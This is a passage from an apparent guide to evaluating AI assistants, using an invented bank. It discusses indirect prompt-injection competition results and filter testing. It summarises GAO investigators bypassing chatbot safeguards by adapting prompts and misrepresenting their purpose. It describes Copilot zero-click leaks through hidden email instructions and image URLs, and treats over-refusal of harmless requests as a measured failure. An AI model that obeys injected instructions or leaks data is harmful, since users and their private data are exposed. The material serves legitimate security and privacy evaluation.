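*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in simulated tasks, such as sorting email or reviewing code. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took a harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded most often, 4.8% of the time, in tasks where the model used tools through text, as the bank's assistant does.

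Several developers sponsored the competition that tested their models, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper. Contestants saw the models under random names, which makes favouritism during the attacks unlikely.

The models are from 2025, so these rates do not describe current ones. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. The report also describes a newer, larger challenge that is much closer to testing a deployed assistant, because contestants attack agents inside the software that companies run.

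### What an attack success rate has to state

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with 10 attempts, 63% with 100, and nearly 100% with 1,000. A bank can therefore truthfully report either 1% or 63% for the same assistant, and may choose the smaller number.

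The formula's prediction will be too low for an attacker who learns from each refusal and too high for one who keeps repeating a hopeless idea. The competition shows how far results can differ from the prediction. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every scenario had been equally hard and had received the same number of attempts, a 0.5% success rate would have produced at least one success in about 80% of them. Instead, the successes were concentrated in 13 scenarios, or 35%. This breakdown is more useful to a developer than the 0.5% rate because it shows which scenarios to examine.

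Testers also have to define what counts as an attempt. Contestants could try an attack, read the response and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate is 3.2% if every attempt counts and 12.8% if only submissions do.

The attackers' skill and knowledge matter as much as their number of attempts. Contestants could read the whole earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually lack this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn. But a few skilled contestants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and a different group might have produced quite different ones. Willison (2026), who writes about software and AI, similarly argues that 6,000 failed attempts in one test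 don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail.

Finally, a report should state whether the attackers could adapt. Gray Swan's team took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model and replayed them, unchanged, against every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest model in the live competition, but two others did worse in the replay. The replayed attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, 51% on Nova 1 Premier, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5.

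The result of testing with a fixed list of attacks can depend on which model the attacks were collected from. None of the replayed attacks that had succeeded against Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so a tester who had collected attacks only from Qwen would have given Opus a perfect score. The attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Fixed lists also go out of date as developers learn to block those attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks easily defeated defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

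A complete result for the bank might read: "Two professional security testers, who knew the assistant's instructions and adapted their attacks, reached their goal within 100 attempts in 6 of 40 scenarios (15%)." A fixed list of attacks is still better for comparing two versions of the assistant.

### Testing a filter alone and in place

A bank that finds its assistant too easy to attack may add a filter, and the filter's supplier will probably quote the share of attacks it blocks. The evaluator can find out what the filter adds by sending the same attacks, for example 400 from a fixed list, to the filter alone, to the assistant with the filter off, and to the assistant with the filter on.

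| What the evaluator tests | Result |
|---|---|
| Filter alone | Blocks 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Assistant without the filter | 60 of 400 attacks succeed (15%) |
| Whole assistant | 24 of 400 attacks succeed (6%) |

If the filter and the model had unrelated weaknesses, only 10% of the 15% would succeed, or 1.5% (six attacks). The real figure is four times as high because attacks that get past the filter also tend to work on the model. The filter stopped 36 of the 60 attacks that would have worked, or 60%. This figure matters more to the bank than the supplier's 90%, which is accurate but includes 324 blocked messages that would have failed anyway.

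Testing the whole assistant can also reveal that some dangerous inputs never reach the filter, which a test of the filter alone would not reveal even if the filter scored perfectly. For example, a filter that checks only what the customer types will miss an instruction in a payment reference. The bank might also have connected the filter to the app but not to the phone line.

The evaluator needs a separate copy of the assistant to switch the filter off. With just the finished product, the evaluator could measure only the 6%. Because the list is fixed, the evaluator should follow it by having people try to get past the filter and the model together.

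### Refusing harmless requests

An assistant that refuses every request will stop every attack, so evaluators need to report the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the assistant refuses, alongside the attack success rate. Even an overly cautious assistant will answer ordinary questions about opening hours, so the test needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, a customer may ask how criminals copy bank cards because a strange charge has just appeared on their statement.

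Testers can write such requests in pairs. For each request that the assistant should refuse, a fraud specialist writes a similar one that it should answer, and a second specialist confirms that answering would do no harm. Suppose the bank's assistant refuses 30 of 250 harmless look-alikes (12%) but only 2 of 250 plain questions (0.8%). It is then reacting to words such as "fraud" and "stolen", which customers in trouble are especially likely to use, rather than refusing questions in general.

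Graders need a rule for answers that politely avoid the question. If a customer asks how to recognise a fake text message and the assistant replies only that security is very important, the answer should count as a refusal because the customer has learned nothing. The filter logs can then show whether the refusal came from a filter or the model.

Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because none of their questions gives a model reason to refuse. Only Anthropic's models refused. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of tries, which lowered its score for 16 correct answers from 67.4% to 63.0%. The questions do not resemble harmful ones, so a test with harmless questions that do would probably find more refusals.

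A tighter filter, like stricter instructions, can make an assistant refuse more harmless requests that look like attacks. Successful attacks might fall from 24 to 8 of 400 while refusals of these look-alikes rise from 30 to 75 of 250. Whether that is an improvement depends on what a successful attack could do. If the assistant cannot move money, turning away 30% of worried customers may well do more harm than the attacks the filter stops.

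### The dispute over the GAO tests

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, secretly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan violent attacks. They randomly assigned two assistants to each of two scenarios, an attack meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on November 18, identifies the assistants by letter instead of name, so nobody can use the results to rank the products.

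Each assistant's safeguards activated, for example by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got around them every time. Each of the four assistants took less than 12 hours to produce information that GAO, after research and interviews with experts, judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, gives more detail about the design. The investigators started with prewritten prompts from published sources, which failed on all four assistants, and then adapted to the answers they received. They would have ended a test after 24 working hours without a useful result. If they had stopped after the prewritten prompts, they would have reported an attack success rate of 0% for all four assistants.

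News outlets and companies described the outcome differently. In *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, Dille (2026) wrote that the guardrails "failed to prevent" the plans. GAO instead wrote in its summary that its prompts triggered the safeguards and that it was able to circumvent them. In *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, Mascaro (2026) reports that Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. Mascaro also reports that Google said GAO had tested earlier models.

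One can reasonably object to the word "failed", because the safeguards detected the danger, blocked the prewritten prompts and forced the investigators to put in more effort to get results. Nobody seriously expects a safeguard to stop every determined attacker, and these may well stop people who are less persistent or have less time.

The argument for "failed" is that safeguards exist to keep dangerous help from attackers, and in all four tests that help got through. Brinsa argues that a safeguard can trigger without producing a good outcome. Brinsa also reports that OpenAI, in its reply to GAO, said it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's answers and judged that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. That count may be accurate, but an attacker needs only one useful conversation, and individually acceptable answers can add up to a plan. OpenAI also compared the answers with its own policy,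 while GAO asked whether someone could use the information.

"Failed" is therefore a fair description of the outcome, but it is misleading if readers take it to mean that the safeguards did nothing. GAO ran one test per assistant, so its results cannot establish a failure rate. They also cannot show how much the safeguards slowed the investigators, because nobody ran the same tests without the safeguards. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

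An evaluator who got a similar result for the bank could avoid the argument by reporting both facts with their limits: "The safeguards triggered in all four tests, and testers who adapted their approach bypassed them each time within 12 hours."

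## Testing privacy

The invented bank's assistant could refuse every request for another customer's address while the bank kept each conversation for years and sold copies to advertisers. An evaluator therefore has to examine both what the assistant reveals in its answers and how the provider handles people's data: what it collects, how long it keeps the data, who else gets it and whether anyone trains models on it. Conversation tests cover only the answers, so the evaluator also needs documents, settings, network traffic and logs to examine the provider's data handling.

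### Information in its proper setting

An evaluator has to define privacy failures before counting them. Philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity works well for testing. It holds that privacy is intact when information flows as its setting allows. A flow has five features: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a bank may tell its fraud team that a customer paid for a hotel in Lisbon, but the customer's employer would be the wrong recipient for the same information. IMDA gives the example of a banking chatbot that may show a service representative a customer's account number, which the representative needs, but not an unrelated detail such as the customer's home address.

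Privacy differs from secrecy, which means keeping information from everyone else. A customer's balance is private even though many bank employees can see it. Privacy also differs from security, which means keeping unauthorized people out. If the bank used a customer's call about debt to sell them a loan, it would violate their privacy without any breach of security. A thief who stole the bank's source code would breach its security without learning anything about a customer.

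The weakness of contextual integrity is that people disagree about which information flows a setting allows. The evaluator should therefore write down the permitted flows before testing, based on the law, the bank's promises and what customers expect. Readers can then dispute the rules separately from the results.

### Four kinds of leak in an answer

The assistant's answers can leak information in four ways, and the evaluator can test for all of them with fictitious customers.

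Leaks between customers can happen without an attacker. To save money, the bank's software might store the answer to a common question and reuse it. If it stores "Your balance is €412" without noting whose balance that is, the next person to ask may receive it. The evaluator can test for this in four steps:

1. Log in as one fictitious customer and mention something unmistakable, such as a village that does not exist.
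2. Log in as another on a different device and ask the same questions in the same words.
3. Repeat this with several hundred conversations at once, because some mix-ups happen only when the system is busy.
4. Search the second customer's answers for anything that belongs to the first.

To test whether the assistant gives users access beyond their permissions, the evaluator lists who may see what, then makes requests that should be allowed and requests that should be refused. At the bank, the list might include a joint account holder, a parent with access to a child's savings, and a daughter whose authority over her father's account ended yesterday. The daughter's case matters because the assistant may rely on a copy of the permissions made last week. IMDA also suggests adding unnecessary sensitive details to a customer's file, asking a general question about the customer, and checking whether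 the answer includes those details.

To test memory, the evaluator first decides which information should carry over between conversations. A customer may want the assistant to remember that she prefers Polish, but not that she asked about debt advice, especially if her husband uses the same tablet. The evaluator mentions the debt, then asks about something loosely related in a new conversation to see whether the debt comes up. The evaluator then deletes the memory and asks again in another new conversation. The deletion has failed if the model still receives the memory, even if it no longer appears on the settings page.

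To test whether an assistant keeps its instructions confidential, the evaluator places a unique, meaningless phrase in the system prompt and tries to extract it. Searching for the phrase detects word-for-word copying, but a grader still has to look for paraphrases and translations. A leaked system prompt usually harms the bank more than its customers, but the leak becomes a privacy problem if the prompt contains a database password. The evaluator should therefore also read the prompt. This takes minutes and may reveal more than hundreds of attacks would.

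The wording and language of a request affect all these tests. IMDA recommends plain questions, half-completed forms ("Name: John Doe, Email:"), the opening words of a real record, and examples in which an assistant has already leaked something. In the Singapore pilot, the testing firm Vulcan examined a manufacturer's internal chatbot and found that role-play was the most effective attack and that safeguards could hold in English but fail in Chinese. The bank's evaluator therefore needs to run every test in Spanish and Polish as well as English.

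### A canary test with 50 fake records

When an assistant produces a stranger's phone number, testers may not know whether it leaked the number or made it up. They can avoid this ambiguity by planting a canary, a fake record whose details exist nowhere else.

Suppose the evaluator creates 50 fake customers, each with a unique name, address, phone number and payment reference. Some also have letters of complaint on file, as real customers do. The test user is another fake customer with no right to see any of these records. The evaluator writes 40 questions for each record, 2,000 in total, spread across the bank's three languages.

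| Type of question | Questions | Answers containing a canary |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a named customer's details | 500 | 0 |
| Request with a false excuse, such as working for the fraud team | 500 | 2 |
| Opening words of the record, with a request to continue | 500 | 6 |
| Ordinary question that happens to share a word with the record | 500 | 1 |
| All | 2,000 | 9 (0.45%) |

The evaluator counts every appearance of a leaked detail. The 9 answers contain 14, because some give both an address and a phone number. The details come from 4 of the 50 records, and all four customers have a letter of complaint on file. Someone at the bank had added the complaints folder to the search index by mistake.

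More worryingly, the software gave the model text containing a canary 31 times, according to the logs. In 22 of those cases, the canary was kept from the test user only because the model left it out or the output filter blocked it. If the bank tightened the filter, the 9 leaks might fall to zero, but the model would still receive a canary 31 times, and a cleverer attacker could bring the leaks back. Removing the folder from the index should bring both numbers to zero.

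A search for the exact phone number would miss one that the assistant wrote out in words or split up with spaces. The evaluator's software should allow for such changes, and a person should read a sample of the answers. That person can also count the answers in which the assistant tried to give an address but gave a false one. A made-up address is not a leak, but it shows that the assistant did not refuse the request. IMDA calls the share of answers in which the assistant tries to comply, successfully or not, the compliance rate.

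IMDA warns that canaries can affect how an application behaves and recommends using them sparingly. Fifty fake records are unlikely to disturb a large bank's database, but fifty fake fee schedules could easily disrupt the document search. If no canary appears, that limits how common leaks can be but does not rule them out.

The evaluator also checks whether authorised users can still get their own data, by logging in as each of the 50 fake customers and asking four questions about that customer's account. If the assistant answers 191 of the 200 questions correctly and refuses the other 9, its false refusal rate is 4.5%. This check also shows whether the leak test worked. If someone had disconnected the lookup tool from the test copy, it could not have leaked anything, but the customers would not have received their own data either. After a repair, the evaluator should repeat both tests, in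 case the assistant now refuses more legitimate questions.

### Data that leaves unseen

In June 2025, security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work email, chats and files. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot pass on private data, even if the recipient clicked nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. According to *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a consultant's guide, EchoLeak also showed that sensitivity labels, which organisations attach to confidential documents, could fail under some conditions.

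Related flaws kept appearing. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes one that could have allowed data theft after a single click. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026), apparently about the same flaw, reports that it exposed company files and login codes. ReLeak, a set of three attacks that again needed only an email, followed in December. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Microsoft had patched all three by November 15 and that the researchers knew of no real attacks.

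A permission test would miss these flaws, because Copilot is supposed to read the user's email. A test that checks only Copilot's answers could miss them too. In ReLeak, data could leave through the web address of an image. When a program loads an image from an attacker's server, it sends the server the full address, which can contain stolen text.

To test for this, the evaluator can put a canary in the test user's own files, repeat the earlier test for indirect prompt injection, and watch the outgoing connections. The evaluator should try to get past any block on outgoing traffic rather than rely on its documentation, because ReLeak got past one such documented block. After a flaw is fixed, the evaluator should also test variants of the attack, because Microsoft had to deal with several related flaws in eighteen months.

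### Following the data

What the provider does with data in normal operation calls for other evidence, and each kind has a blind spot.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and contracts | What the bank and its suppliers promise, and what they allow themselves to do | Whether they keep their promises |
| Settings | What the system should do today | Whether it does so, and whether someone will change the setting tomorrow |
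| Network traffic | What leaves a customer's device and which company receives it | What the recipient does with it |
| Logs and storage | What the bank holds and who has opened it | Copies in places that nobody searched |

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines the privacy policies that applied in May 2025 to the consumer chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stanford researchers started with each company's main policy, followed its links, and opened new accounts to collect the documents that users see when they sign up or change settings. OpenAI alone relied on at least six documents. The researchers then compared the policies using categories based mainly on California's privacy law.

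All six companies appeared to train their models on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, and others offered no way to do so. Some kept chats indefinitely, and four appeared to include children's chats in training. The researchers write "appear" because a policy may permit something the company doesn't do, or may describe its practice too vaguely. The results don't apply to the invented bank, which has its own contract with its model supplier. The bank's evaluator should read that contract and follow the same series of links from the bank's privacy page.

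Settings can undo what a contract seems to promise. TechRadar's *This new Microsoft 365 Copilot feature could throw your GDPR compliance into question* explains how to turn off "flex routing", an option that can process data outside the European Union. An evaluator should therefore record the settings with a date and ask who can change them.

In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) used ten popular AI browser extensions on ordinary and private pages and recorded what the browser sent out. Nine of the ten assistants produced their answers on remote servers, and some sent those servers the full contents of the page the user was viewing. One, Merlin, collected what users typed into forms, including medical details on a university health site and a social security number on a US tax site. Merlin and Sider also sent identifiers for chats and users to Google Analytics,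 a service that measures how people use websites.

The study also tested whether assistants build profiles of their users. The researchers revealed a fictitious user's location, age, gender, wealth and interests through browsing, then asked questions to see whether the assistant had picked up these details. Four of the assistants showed signs of profiling on all five attributes, while Perplexity and TinaMind showed no strong signs. The study tested 2025 versions, so its method is now more useful than its ranking. For the bank, the method is not enough on its own, because recording traffic on a customer's phone shows only what the app sends to the bank. The bank forwards the text to its model supplier from its own servers, so the evaluator also needs the records of those connections.

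A canary can also test deletion. The evaluator mentions a unique phrase in a written chat and on a phone call, then searches the bank's storage, backups and analytics tools for it after the promised deletion date. The evaluator can also give the assistant an email address created for the test. If an advertisement arrives there, someone has passed the address on. An empty inbox is only weak evidence that the address wasn't shared, since a company can share data without anyone sending an email.

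### How the Dutch verdict on Copilot changed

The Dutch data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) of Microsoft 365 Copilot for education combined most of these methods. EU law requires a DPIA before an organisation uses personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. The firm Privacy Company did the assessments for SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research, so its client represented Copilot's customers rather than Microsoft.

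| Date | Risks | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Four high, plus seven groups of smaller ones | Do not use it for now |
| September 2025 | Two medium, nine low | Consider limited use, with precautions |
| May 2026 | Two medium remain | Unchanged |

PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* (2025) describes privacy testing of Copilot. The assessors intercepted network traffic while using Copilot on Windows, on Macs and in a browser, and found 208 types of telemetry event, which are automatic reports about how people use the software. They also examined Microsoft's replies to requests for personal data, which people in the EU have a legal right to make. When some fields came back empty, Microsoft said it collected no data for them. An evaluator can compare such a reply with the intercepted traffic to see whether anything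 is missing.

The assessors also asked Copilot questions, and one answer suggested five scientific papers with different titles but gave the same source for all of them. Made-up answers about real people are a data protection problem because EU law requires personal data to be accurate. Privacy-Web's *Privacy risico's voor Microsoft Copilot in kaart* lists incorrect and incomplete personal data in answers as the fourth high risk. People also could not adequately inspect the data that Microsoft collects about them to run the service.

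Computable, a Dutch IT news outlet, summarised the 213-page first report, which led SURF to advise against using Copilot. The Dutch justice ministry's unit that deals with large software suppliers likewise concluded in *Memo M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (gemeente.nu, 2025) that organisations could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the rules.

The two risks still rated medium by September 2025 were inaccurate personal data and Microsoft's practice of keeping usage data for 18 months with names replaced by codes. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) shows that the improvement was conditional. Microsoft had taken some measures and only announced others, and the assessors could not yet verify all of them. The low ratings also hold only if institutions take measures of their own, such as blocking Copilot's access to the Bing search engine.

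*DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) gives Microsoft's account of the latest reassessment. It correctly emphasises that the four high risks "have now been mitigated or reduced", but two of them remain at medium. Microsoft argues that Copilot complies with the law because users are supposed to check its answers, and that the 18 months apply to diagnostic data, not customers' content. The second argument is weaker than it sounds because detailed usage data can sometimes identify a person even without a name.

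Institutions have taken the verdict as permission to proceed carefully. Kuipers (2026), in *Eerste UT’ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI*, reports that the University of Twente planned a pilot with 250 employees while SURF still saw some privacy risks. But a favourable DPIA is weak evidence of resistance to attacks. News of SearchLeak broke three weeks after Microsoft published its account of the May reassessment, and neither of the remaining medium risks concerned that kind of flaw. Such assessments can also become outdated quickly. Økonomistyrelsen's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), the Danish government agency's own 245-page assessment of Copilot, reached its second version twelve weeks after the first.

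### An illness nobody mentioned

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant how to spend less, and it suggests a cheaper way to travel to "your dialysis appointments". The customer never mentioned an illness, but the model inferred it from taxi fares and payments to a clinic. A canary test would not detect a problem, because the customer had every right to see those transactions and no one else's data appeared.

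Contextual integrity explains the discomfort. Customers let the bank see their payments so that it can run their accounts, but they never agreed to provide a diagnosis, which is a different type of information. There is good reason to treat the remark as minor if the customer had asked about medical spending and the assistant did not store the diagnosis, because the assistant told only the customer, who already knew. It is much more serious if the assistant stores the diagnosis in its memory, where staff who take over the conversation can read it.

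The evaluator can create pairs of fictitious accounts that differ only in payments to a clinic, ask the same 100 questions from each, and compare the answers, the memory and the notes for staff. Wrong guesses count too, because a false diagnosis on file can do as much harm as a true one. The risk is realistic, given research cited by Vekaria and colleagues in which a language model's first guess about people's private characteristics from their online posts was right 85% of the time.

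Providers can limit such inferences, but then customers need to know how. Kimmijser describes a filter that helps prevent Copilot from drawing conclusions about employees from workplace messages. PPC Land reports that Microsoft had published only four sentences about the filter's purpose by September 2025, so customers could hardly tell what it blocked or whether it also removed legitimate answers.

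### Files that an employee may open

Suppose the bank also gives its staff an assistant that searches internal files. An employee asks what managers earn, and the assistant quotes a salary spreadsheet that someone shared with the whole company by mistake three years ago. The employee already had permission to open the file but would not have found it without the assistant.

The *PSC M365 Copilot Privacy Impact Assessment* from New Zealand's Public Service Commission states that Copilot uses only content the user already has permission to access, but may worsen existing problems such as over-sharing. IBD (2025), which advises Dutch municipalities on information security, warns that Copilot can reach poorly restricted documents even if the user lacks the necessary access. The two accounts seem to conflict, perhaps because "access" can mean what the software allows or what the person's job requires.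 Testing permissions on the actual installation would settle which account applies.

The assistant in the salary example passes a permission test, and its supplier can fairly say that it worked as designed. The result is still a privacy failure, because the spreadsheet reached people outside the setting it was meant for. Before the bank introduced the assistant, the file was protected by being hard to find, and the bank removed that protection without replacing it. The evaluator should attribute the failure to the bank and name the over-shared folder as the cause, so that nobody wastes time retraining the model.

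To find such files, the evaluator can ask the same 100 sensitive questions from accounts with different roles and show the files' owners what the assistant returned. If the assistant quotes 60 files that the accounts were permitted to open, but the owners say 14 of them were never meant for the role that received them, the bank needs to know both that the permission test had 0 failures and that the contextual test had 14.

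### Reading real conversations

Some privacy questions require real conversations. For example, the bank may filter out names and health details before it stores a chat. Invented chats can test whether the filter recognises a typical name, but customers write things that no tester would think of. King and colleagues note that people may disclose far more about themselves in a chat than in a form or a search query. The evaluator needs to check whether the filter removes these disclosures, but customers would least like a stranger to read them.

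Reading the stored chats creates, by the evaluator's own definition, a new flow of information to a recipient that customers did not have in mind. The bank can reduce the intrusion by having software search the chats first and by giving the evaluator only a small random sample. The evaluator would read the sample on the bank's premises, copy only counts, and record every chat opened. The bank should also tell customers that outside assessors may read conversations, and its lawyers should confirm that the law allows such reading.

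Suppose the evaluator reads 400 stored chats and finds that 36 of them (9%) still contain a name or a health detail. That finding could lead the bank to protect a million conversations a month, which probably justifies the intrusion. A slightly more precise figure would not justify reading 40,000 chats. Reading real chats to find out whether one customer can see another's balance would also be unjustified, because the evaluator can test that with fake customers without exposing anyone.

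## Deciding how much to test

An evaluator could question the fictional bank's assistant for years and still think of something new to ask, so a report needs to show how much the tests covered and why the evaluator stopped there.

### Coverage, prompts and pass rates

Coverage is the share of a defined set that the tests reached. The set might be a list of risks, the languages the assistant speaks, or every combination of risk and language. Readers can't tell what a claim to have covered 95% of the risks means until somebody publishes the list.

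People often mistake a large number of prompts, or a high pass rate, for good coverage. Suppose the bank could show its customers either of these two test reports:

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers tested | 9,000 | 1,800 |
| Where | English, in the app | English, Spanish and Polish, in the app, on the website and by phone |
| Coverage of the nine combinations of language and channel | 1 of 9 (11%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |
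| Answers that passed | 8,910 (99%) | 1,692 (94%) |

Report A has five times as many answers and a better pass rate, but a Polish caller can learn nothing from it. Report B's lower pass rate may only mean that its testers focused on the areas where the assistant had problems.

Some combinations are also far more common than others. If 60% of the bank's conversations take place in English in the app, Report A covers 11% of the combinations but 60% of the conversations. An evaluator should report both figures, because rare situations can still be dangerous.

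### Choosing the risks

Singapore's IMDA published version 1.0 of its testing guide in January 2026. It tells testers to start by listing the common ways people use the product, then check which risks apply to each use and judge which of those risks matter enough to test in detail. For a finer ranking, testers can rate each risk by severity and likelihood.

How severe a failure would be depends on what is at stake, who could be hurt, whether the public can use the assistant and which other systems it connects to. A failure is more likely if nobody checks the answers, if there are too many to check, if users can type anything, or if the tasks are complicated. Extra training also makes failure more likely, because it can weaken the model's safeguards. At the bank, leaking one customer's data to another would be severe, because the assistant is open to the public and connected to real accounts.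 Such a leak is also fairly likely, because the assistant handles a million conversations a month and nobody checks its answers before they go out. Giving the wrong opening hours is just as likely but does much less harm.

According to IMDA, organisations generally treat a risk as important if a bad answer could damage their reputation or put them in legal trouble. An outside evaluator should start with harm to customers instead, because some harms never lead to press coverage or a lawsuit. The guide also suggests that leaks may matter less for a medical chatbot that only staff use. The salary spreadsheet in the previous section is a reason to be careful with that assumption, and IMDA recommends a simple test even for risks that seem minor.

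Suppose the bank's evaluator settles on five risks: the assistant hides that it is an AI, makes false claims about how it works, quotes a wrong fee when a customer rewords a question, obeys an attacker, or reveals another customer's data.

### From 5 risks to 9,000 answers

IMDA then sets the amount of testing by breadth and depth and expects more of both when the stakes are higher. Breadth is the range of topics, users and types of request. Depth is how thoroughly testers examine each one, for example by repeating prompts, adding unusual cases and looking at the worst run as well as the average.

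For breadth, the bank's evaluator combines the five risks with four kinds of user (ordinary customers, inexperienced customers, people acting for someone else, and fraudsters), three languages and three channels:

5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 combinations

For depth, the evaluator writes ten prompts for each combination and runs each prompt five times:

180 × 10 × 5 = 9,000 answers

That gives 360 different prompts for each risk. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, though it acknowledges that no number is right for every test. The plan has more than either range, but each combination has only ten prompts, too few to conclude much about, for instance, fraudsters who phone in Spanish.

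Even five runs can miss a problem, since a prompt that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of a prompt's failure rate settled after roughly 20 to 50 runs, and suggests adding runs only until that happens. Fifty runs of every prompt would give the bank 90,000 answers to grade. Even the 9,000 answers from five runs would take one person 150 hours at a minute each, which is more than many projects took in the Singapore pilot.

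### Testing every pair

Software testers have long shrunk such a plan by choosing a small set of combinations, called a covering array, in which every pair of values appears at least once. Every risk is then tested in every language, every language in every channel, and so on.

The bank needs at least 20 combinations, because five risks and four kinds of user make 20 pairs and each test can contain only one of them. Twenty are also enough if the evaluator spreads the languages and channels carefully. This table is one solution, in which each cell is a combination to test:

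| Risk | Ordinary customer | Inexperienced customer | Acting for someone else | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides that it is an AI | English, app | Spanish, phone | Polish, website | English, app |
| Makes false claims about itself | Spanish, website | Polish, app | English, phone | Spanish, website |
| Quotes a wrong fee | Polish, phone | English, website | Spanish, app | Polish, phone |
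| Obeys an attacker | English, app | Spanish, phone | Polish, website | English, app |
| Reveals another customer's data | Spanish, website | Polish, app | English, phone | Spanish, website |

With ten prompts run five times each, the plan needs 1,000 answers instead of 9,000. It would reliably reach a fault that depends on two values, such as one assistant leaking data to anyone who phones.

Testing every pair of values can miss faults that appear only when three values combine. In the transparency tests, the assistant failed to identify itself as an AI in Polish phone calls. The only Polish phone calls in the table are about fees, so a grader who checks only the fee would not notice the missing announcement. Covering every set of three values would catch this fault, but takes at least 60 combinations. *TestifAI* (2026) describes the same trade-off for tests that distort a system's input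 in several ways at once.

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how much testing by pairs can miss. They asked four AI models 1,500 questions about pictures, distorting both the picture and the wording. Each was distorted in five ways at four strengths, which made 400 combinations per question. Because they ran all 400, they could check what any smaller set of tests would have found.

Some questions passed every test that distorted only the picture or only the wording. For the two Qwen models, 26% to 29% of these questions failed under at least one condition that distorted both. A set of 25 conditions that covered every pair found only 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions. Trying the 25 harshest conditions found 65% to 68%, and starting with the conditions that had most often made other models fail found about 80%.

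The tests used small models and questions about pictures, so the percentages won't carry over to a bank. The ranking is still useful because it suggests that knowing about past failures helps more than spreading tests evenly. A bank with no test history can reasonably start with pairs. If it has a record of last year's failures, it should test those combinations first and use pairs for the rest.

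### Spending a limited budget

Suppose the bank can afford 3,000 answers. It could cut every part of the full plan by two thirds, but then it would examine a misleading remark about the assistant's memory as closely as a leaked address. A better plan divides the money by purpose:

| Purpose | What the evaluator does | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| A small check everywhere | Runs 5 prompts once in each of the 180 combinations | 900 |
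| More on severe risks | Adds 4 prompts, run 5 times each, in the 72 combinations about attackers and leaked data | 1,440 |
| Open-ended search | Lets testers follow up on anything odd | 660 |

The evaluator runs the small check because the ranking of risks may be wrong. If the assistant often fails on a supposedly minor risk in the first 900 answers, the evaluator can move money to testing that risk.

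The evaluator can also run fewer repeats. IMDA suggests running the full set once and repeating only some prompts, such as those with borderline answers. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes using the first few runs to learn which kinds of prompt tend to fail, then repeating similar prompts that have passed so far.

The reserve is for red teaming, in which testers don't know in advance what they will need. *CART* (2026) describes an automated version that starts broadly, follows up on weaknesses as it finds them, and varies its later prompts to avoid repetition. In every system where the two methods could be compared, it found more failures than replaying a fixed list of prompts did. *CART* cautions that such results do not estimate failure rates in real use, so the bank's evaluator should leave the 660 red-teaming answers out of the published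 rate.

For some risks, running more prompts is a poor use of money. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a harm is rare enough, no fixed list of prompts short enough to run can provide useful evidence that it is absent. If the bank worries about a leak that might happen once in a million conversations, it will probably learn more from a programmer who spends a day checking whether the lookup tool can ever return another customer's account than from a tester who asks another thousand questions.

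### Setting the pass mark in advance

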